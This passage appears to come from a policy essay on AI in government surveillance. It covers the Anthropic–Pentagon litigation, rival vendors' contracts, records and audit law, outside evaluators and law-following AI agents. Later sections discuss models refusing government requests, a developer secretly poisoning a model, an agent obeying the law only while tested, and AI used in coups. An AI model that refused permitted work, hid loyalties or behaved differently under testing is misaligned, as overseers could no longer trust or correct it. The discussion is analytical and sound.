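| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the supplier loses | Work on national security systems | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for covered technology |
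| Notice | None to the supplier, but the Pentagon must explain itself to Congress | To the supplier beforehand, or as soon as practicable in an emergency |
| Where to sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation under the 2018 Act. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

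### The California judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut it. The government then argued that the company might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it, and that many suppliers could try the same thing. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

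Lin held that such distrust does not meet section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one while negotiating with the company. Hegseth had told Congress that no milder measure would be enough, but he had not discussed any. The government conceded that no statute authorised his ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

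Under the First Amendment, the government may not punish a company for its speech. Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the government's actions, and whether the government would have acted the same way without them. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't believe this, partly because the government had never mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

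Lin entered final judgment and vacated the designation, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) explain in a law firm's note on the ruling. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from other companies. Her judgment therefore protects a company from punishment for its usage policy without requiring any agency to accept that policy.

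### The D.C. Circuit's decision

A month later, on 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the 2018 Act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude. The company teaches its models a set of principles, which sometimes lead Claude to refuse requests. Katsas noted that such limits had stopped government users more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contractual bans covered an overseas operation then in progress. He concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

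The majority read the Act's verbs as not requiring bad intent. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control a product, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking to "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

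Katsas rejected the free speech claim because he saw no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his argument, which relies on the sequence of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults were a poor guide to whether the decision was lawful. He also found it sufficient that Anthropic received notice promptly after its exclusion and had a chance to contest the decision.

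Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the Act, concluding from its wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a certain risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Because she thought the Act did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide the constitutional questions.

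### Comparing the rulings

Both courts could be right about their statutes, because "any person" who might "manipulate" a product is a wider category than "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system. Henderson's objection is still strong, because nearly every software licence restricts what the buyer may do, and the majority's definition seems to cover any supplier able to enforce its licence. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

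Katsas's evidence does not fit the two bans well. Lin found that the bans were purely contractual, and the refusals she details, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. But he is right more broadly that a model trained to follow certain values may refuse an order in a situation nobody tested, and that the Pentagon has reason to care about this. The same concern applies to Anthropic's competitors, which also train their models to refuse some requests.

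On free speech, both courts inferred more from the timing of events than it can support. Katsas relied on Anthropic having been outspoken for years without punishment, and Lin on its restrictions having been in place for years without complaint. The new development in February 2026 was a public refusal, so timing alone can't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity. The insults in Hegseth's post and the reference to the press in Michael's memo favour Lin's reading. Hegseth's deadline favours Katsas's, because it was for agreeing to a contract term rather than for ending public criticism.

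For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with most of the rest of the government. MeriTalk described much the same division in April, after the preliminary rulings. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

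### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI's published wording barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Critics quickly noticed a gap, because public posts are not private information and an agency could argue that records for sale to anyone aren't either. The wording might therefore have allowed the searches that worried Anthropic.

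A few days later, OpenAI published stronger terms. They bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking or monitoring through "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed first deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On paper, the new terms were close to one of Anthropic's two bans. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a security risk for insisting on that ban.

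The difference is in the ban's qualifying words. The ban applies "consistent with applicable laws", and defence officials have maintained since at least 2021 that buying location data without a warrant is lawful. It also covers only "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst ran a model over bought data on a million phones to find a foreign agent, and the model also worked out the names and routines of 3,000 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it had not tracked those Americans deliberately. A court might disagree, but the Americans are not parties to the contract and would probably have no right to enforce it.

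OpenAI can see more of how its customer uses its models than Anthropic could. It said it would run the models in its own cloud, keep control of its safety filters and have security-cleared employees involved. These arrangements could reveal or even block a breach. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

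### Eight replacements

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for lawful operational use. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models. The list included Google, which had withdrawn from Project Maven, and cloud companies that could host several models at once, so the Pentagon would depend less on any one supplier's policy.

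Google's return to military work shows most clearly how far the industry had moved since 2018. According to press reports in April, its classified agreement allowed any lawful government purpose. The agreement said that Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. This statement of intent is weaker than Anthropic's bans, because violating those would at least have been a breach of contract. More than 600 employees urged Pichai to refuse classified work, compared with the thousands who protested in 2018, when the company backed down.

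The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. Its technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. If other suppliers took on all of that work, the leakage rate, measured by amount of work, was about 100%.

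That figure measures ordinary work such as summarising reports and writing code, most of which Anthropic never objected to. It does not show whether Anthropic's two bans prevented anything. That would require counting the mass surveillance searches and autonomous strikes that the Pentagon ran on Claude before the break and on its replacements afterwards. The count for Claude was zero if the Pentagon kept to its contract, and any count for the replacements would be classified.

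The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Amodei discussed cooperation with senior White House staff. According to press reports cited in the judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really think Anthropic was a saboteur. It also suggests that a supplier keeps some bargaining power as long as it has something its competitors lack.

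### The draft clause and NSPM-11

The administration then tried to extend the Pentagon's approach. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, published a draft AI clause for its standing contracts with commercial suppliers. The clause would give the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and would override the vendor's commercial terms where the two conflicted. It would also bar AI systems from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

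That last requirement goes further than the "any lawful use" clause because it affects how the model behaves, as well as what the customer may do with it. A developer that had trained its model to decline requests to compile files on named people might have to supply agencies with a version that complied. The draft also barred vendors from training their models on government data, a protection many private customers have to negotiate for. Contractors objected to the draft, and the agency extended the comment period.

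Contracts would then create different rules for government and commercial users. A bank that used a language model to track its critics could lose access for violating the developer's usage policy. A government agency using the same model for the same purpose would be limited only by law, which restricts it less than one might expect when the data is public or bought.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the directive NSPM-11, which replaced Memorandum 25. It bars vendors from keeping the power to disable an AI system that the government has put into service. The directive also requires agencies to terminate contracts with vendors that repeatedly act inconsistently with its policy, and it forbids unlawful surveillance.

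The rule against disabling systems would have made no difference to Claude Gov, since Anthropic could not switch it off. It matters more for a model that runs in a developer's own cloud, as OpenAI's does. A safety filter blocks individual prompts rather than turning off the whole system, but an officer whose request it keeps rejecting may see little difference. The directive leaves room for argument about whether a safeguard amounts to a veto, and the threat of termination gives vendors a reason to settle such arguments in the government's favour.

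The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal. Memorandum 25 came with a list of forbidden practices, whereas the limits in NSPM-11 depend on what counts as unlawful. The government's lawyers usually decide that first, often in documents that the public cannot see. The governance policy that the directive ordered could add detail, but an administration that objects to vendors' limits because they go beyond the law is unlikely to write equivalent limits for itself.

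### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's argument that the law lags behind AI capabilities is strongest on surveillance. Models can now identify many people from their writing for a few dollars each, and a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law has not caught up. The argument also applies to weapons. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it.

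The case for the government rests mainly on its accountability to voters. AFPI, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepted that national security cannot end judicial review and that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argued that a company cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He is right that nobody elected Amodei. Google's experience also shows how little the public can rely on a company's principles, which the company can quickly abandon.

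A supplier that declines to sell for one purpose has no veto, though, if the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors, and within seven months nearly all of the classified work had moved to them. The worry would be more serious if a single company had a model that no competitor could match, or if it could cut off a system in the middle of a battle. NSPM-11 addresses the second danger directly, and an agency can reduce the first by using several suppliers. Neither measure requires the government to punish a company for refusing.

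Elections are a poor check on classified programmes. Voters did not know about Project SHAMROCK for most of its 30 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former military leaders, civil liberties groups and a group of Catholic theologians also filed in its support. This range of supporters shows that people who disagree about much else were uneasy about leaving the matter to the Pentagon, though it doesn't settle the legal question.

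A third view is that Congress should set the limits, since it is elected and its rules would apply whichever company supplied the model. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance, autonomous killing and the launch of nuclear weapons. A statute would stay in force after a change of administration, and companies could not negotiate it away.

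Congress would have to define its terms more carefully than the companies did. American law has no settled definition of "mass surveillance", so a ban that didn't define it would leave officials to decide whether it covered a search of 50,000 phones near a military base. A workable rule might set a threshold for the number of people affected, or require a judge's approval before anyone uses a model to identify Americans in bulk data. Congress has also been slow to act, as it was with the 2024 bill on data purchases.

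## Courts, audits and public records when a company does the state's work

A limit on surveillance does little unless someone can find out that an agency broke it and act on it. When an agency collects data itself, a defendant can challenge the search, members of the public can ask for the records and auditors can inspect the system. Those checks weaken when a company supplies the data. But people can sue a company for conduct that would give them no claim against the government.

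### Evidence at trial

A defendant who invokes the exclusionary rule against purchased data must first show that buying it or looking through it was a search, which the Supreme Court has not decided. The defendant must then overcome the good-faith exception, which let prosecutors use Google's location data against Okello Chatrie. An agency that bought its data may find it harder to rely on this exception than police who had a warrant. Courts developed it mainly for officers who relied on a warrant, a statute or binding precedent, and an agency buying data may have relied only on its own lawyers. Some judges have counted a prosecutor's advice in an officer's favour, so the difference could be small.

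All of this depends on the defendant knowing about the purchase. Title III generally bars prosecutors from using a wiretap at trial unless they give the defendant the application and the court order at least ten days beforehand. No federal statute requires similar notice of a data purchase. Ordinary disclosure rules cover evidence that prosecutors plan to use or that would help the defence, but if an agent uses the data only as a lead, the case file may not mention it. In the San Luis tunnel case, the public account began with a traffic stop, not with the purchased data.

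Sellers can also require police to keep their products secret. In 2020 the technology news site Protocol reported that Babel Street's terms for Locate X forbade police to use the data as evidence or mention it in legal proceedings. Training slides for Hemisphere, the AT&T call-records programme, told officers to keep its name out of official documents. After finding the number they wanted, officers could get the same records again with an ordinary subpoena and cite only the subpoena.

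The best-documented secrecy agreements cover cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect and reveal their location. In 2011 Baltimore's police and prosecutors promised the FBI not to disclose information about the equipment in court without its approval, and to drop a case if the FBI asked. A detective testified in 2015 that the department had used the device about 4,300 times since 2007. In 2014 officers used one to find Kerron Andrews, who was wanted for attempted murder, in a house where they also found a gun. They had a court order for a pen register, but their application had not mentioned a simulator. A Maryland appeals court held in 2016 that they had needed a warrant, upheld the exclusion of the gun, and criticised the secrecy agreement for keeping judges from doing their constitutional duty. The exclusionary rule helped Andrews once his lawyers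 knew about the device, but many earlier defendants had no chance to invoke it.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that ICE's investigators and the Secret Service had misread their own policies on using cell-site simulators in emergencies, according to FedAgent's *ICE HSI, Secret Service Conducted Unlawful Cell Phone Surveillance*. In one case, ICE thought it needed no warrant because a party had "provided consent". The published report blacked out how often the agencies used the devices with and without warrants.

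### Whose files they are

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to a "system of records", a group of files under an agency's control from which staff retrieve information by a person's name or another identifier. The Act bars an agency from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by joining a protest, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the records fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. It also covers a contractor that operates a system of records for an agency. Officials at the Office of Management and Budget told the Government Accountability Office that privacy requirements for such systems could extend to face recognition vendors (GAO, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2021).

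Agencies have argued since at least 2006 that brokers' databases are not government systems of records under the Privacy Act. Suppose an officer searches a broker's location data, gets results for 400 phones and copies one of them into a case file. The copied entry is now in the agency's records, but the other 399 probably never were, even though the officer saw them all. Agencies also argue that searching a database is not "maintaining" it, but this is weaker because the Act defines "maintain" to include collecting and using. The Act may not cover even an agency's own files if the agency searches them by place, because a system of records is one from which records are retrieved by a person's name or other identifier.

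The Freedom of Information Act has a similar limit. It covers agency records, so a broker generally does not have to answer a request for its own files. When the agency does hold a vendor's documents, it can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, courts usually asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about how much grocery stores received in food stamps. Information now qualifies as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. A surveillance vendor could plausibly claim this protection for its data sources and error rates.

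An agency that builds its own tool can also withhold a lot, because other exemptions protect classified material and investigative techniques. Records requests have still uncovered much of what is known about these purchases, including two sets of documents that agencies held: the location data contracts that the ACLU obtained and the search logs from Danville, Illinois.

### Three audits

Auditors can see documents that agencies withhold from the public. In 2023 the Homeland Security inspector general examined purchases of phone location data by Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service. The E-Government Act of 2002 and department policy require an agency to have an approved privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks and how the agency will handle them, before it buys such technology. All three agencies had bought and used the data without following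 the department's privacy policies. They also lacked the internal controls to make sure that staff followed them (Villegas Bravo, 2024, *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections*). One border official had used the data to track coworkers with no investigative purpose (Cox, 2023, *ICE, CBP, Secret Service All Illegally Used Smartphone Location Data*).

ICE rejected a recommendation to stop using the data until it had an approved assessment. It later told FedScoop that it no longer used such data, but it has since bought the location search tool Webloc. Members of Congress have asked the inspector general for a second investigation. The first checked whether the agencies had complied with the 2002 Act and department policy, and it did not settle whether they needed warrants.

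For a 2021 audit, GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty said they had owned or used face recognition. Three used only their own systems, 12 used only someone else's, and five did both. Fourteen agencies had used systems from outside the federal government in criminal investigations, and only one of them knew which systems its staff were using. GAO had planned to ask about five years of use of other organisations' systems but cut this to two, because some agencies could not vouch for their answers and some staff were relying on memory. These gaps in agencies' knowledge matter more than the number using face recognition, because an agency that does not know which systems its officers use can hardly answer a records request or a defence lawyer's question about them.

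The follow-up, GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), covered seven agencies and four commercial or nonprofit services, including Clearview AI, from October 2019 to March 2022. Six agencies with available data ran about 60,000 searches while requiring no training, a minimum count because some data was missing. The FBI had told officials reviewing one service that certain staff had to take training, but it only recommended the training. Of the 196 FBI staff who used the service, 10 had completed it. Three of the seven agencies had face recognition policies that addressed civil rights.

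The 2023 audit left out systems that governments own, so it can't show whether agencies supervise their own software any better. Auditors also depend on agencies to act on what they find. In 2021 GAO made 26 recommendations to 13 agencies. The agencies accepted nearly all of them but had fully or partly carried out 11 by July 2023. Auditors can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

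### Suing a company, suing the state

The Navy hired an advertising company, Campbell-Ewald, to send recruiting texts to young people who had agreed to receive them. A subcontractor also texted people who had not agreed, including Jose Gomez, who sued under the federal law against unsolicited automated messages. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that the law did not apply to the government, but that Gomez could sue the company, which could not claim the Navy's immunity if it had disobeyed the Navy's instructions. A contractor that does exactly what an agency lawfully asks usually has a defence, so the people it harms may have nobody to sue.

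Government agencies and companies also pay different amounts for the same kind of privacy injury. Stanmore Cooper was a pilot whose HIV status one federal agency had shared with another. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover damages for emotional distress under the Privacy Act, which it read as covering only financial loss. Illinois residents can claim $1,000 or more from a company that takes their faceprints without permission, and they do not have to prove any loss.

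People can sue state and local officials for violating constitutional rights, but the officials often have immunity, and when they lose, their employers nearly always pay. The Supreme Court has made similar suits against federal officials much harder. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites these gaps as a reason to regulate government AI agents before agencies deploy them. Officials still face some risk, because they can be criminally prosecuted and lawsuits can produce court orders as well as damages.

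### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have recently accepted outside inspection that government security work rarely gets. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job would include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and examining how it trains its models. In a White House accord, Anthropic and other companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

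In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings.

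Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges's objection is a good reason not to treat the arrangement like bank supervision, which a bank cannot cancel. It is a less convincing reason to dismiss METR's access, since an evaluator that can publish may still embarrass the company.

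OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

The role that Amodei described covers a developer's own models, training and promises, but not what an army or intelligence service does with a model after buying it, which vendors often can't see. The presidential directives have not publicly filled this gap. President Biden's 2024 framework for national security AI relied almost entirely on internal oversight, according to Just Security. Its replacement, NSPM-11, directs agencies to respect Americans' rights but gives them little information on how to do so, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security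 Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out. A more detailed framework was due in September 2026.

Classified work has some independent oversight, since congressional committees, inspectors general and GAO can all examine secret programmes. Outside evaluators might also be working on classified systems under secret contracts, even if public documents mention none. But the public would not be able to read their findings, whereas it can read most of METR's.

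### Officials who might refuse

Officials who carry out surveillance can refuse to do it, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse an unlawful order or tell others about it. If AI systems did their work, a leader could have the systems trained to obey the leader, and would then need far fewer willing people to seize power or use state surveillance against opponents.

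Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a military under pressure from a rival quickly buys robots to replace soldiers. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first, and the robots then obey some illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues also worry about developers secretly training a model to serve one person, and about a few people having sole access to the strongest systems. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup.

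In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues were writing about systems far more capable than those of the time, and their argument depends on institutions putting such systems in important jobs. They expected public pressure for government AI to follow the law, and made no claim about how many leaders want to seize power. Robot armies would take much more progress than software that reads files and picks targets for investigation, so the danger to surveillance rules could come well before any danger of a coup.

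Human refusal is also a weaker check than the argument implies. The Army found about 1,500 agents to spy on Americans during the Vietnam War, and Project SHAMROCK lasted 30 years. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The Attorney General and his deputy both refused and left office, but the third-ranking official carried out the order that evening. The refusals mattered because they were public and turned opinion against Nixon. A machine's private refusal would not have the same effect unless someone outside the chain of command received a record of it.

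### AI agents that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents obey their users only within the law. They want the law to place duties directly on the agents, without giving them rights, and to require developers to design agents that refuse illegal instructions. The duties would focus on the most important rules, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress enforce this through funding by requiring agencies to show that an AI agent passes a specified test before using it for work such as surveillance or prosecution.

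They would put stricter limits on the state than on companies. Lawsuits and police can probably deter many private users of AI agents that break the law, they argue, whereas immunity protects much of government. In their example, a prison warden withholds a prisoner's medicine to punish him, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person, and the state may be immune. The example is somewhat simplified, because a court might hold officials responsible if they knew the agent was dangerous and used it anyway. But proving what they knew would be harder than proving what a warden did.

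Critics doubt that developers can build law-following AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that trained models are not code in the ordinary sense, so nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on current models' ability to read and interpret statutes rather than on fixed rules, but they accept that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably obey any set of constraints. An agent might also obey the law only while being tested. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the problem of loopholes, quoting a thought experiment about an AI that knows every financial regulation and has the goal of "maximum profit legally".

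Other objections concern the law itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it but damaging when AI does it quickly and at scale. For example, an agent could obey current law perfectly and still read a million people's public posts, where a person might read one stranger's. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that legislators will need to write new laws for agents, and also ask whether a refusal requirement would slow the government's adoption of AI too much.

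When an agency buys data, what an AI agent will do with it can depend on whose reading of the law the agent follows. Suppose an official tells an agent to list everyone who attended a protest. The agent should refuse to hack their phones without a warrant. But if the official gives it location data from a broker, an agent that follows the agency's lawyers will produce the list, while one that predicts how a court would rule might refuse after *Chatrie*. O'Keefe and colleagues find predicting courts more appealing than letting an agent rely on its own legal judgement, but they note that many rules for the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. They also leave open whether Congress could make an agent reject the president's interpretation of the law.
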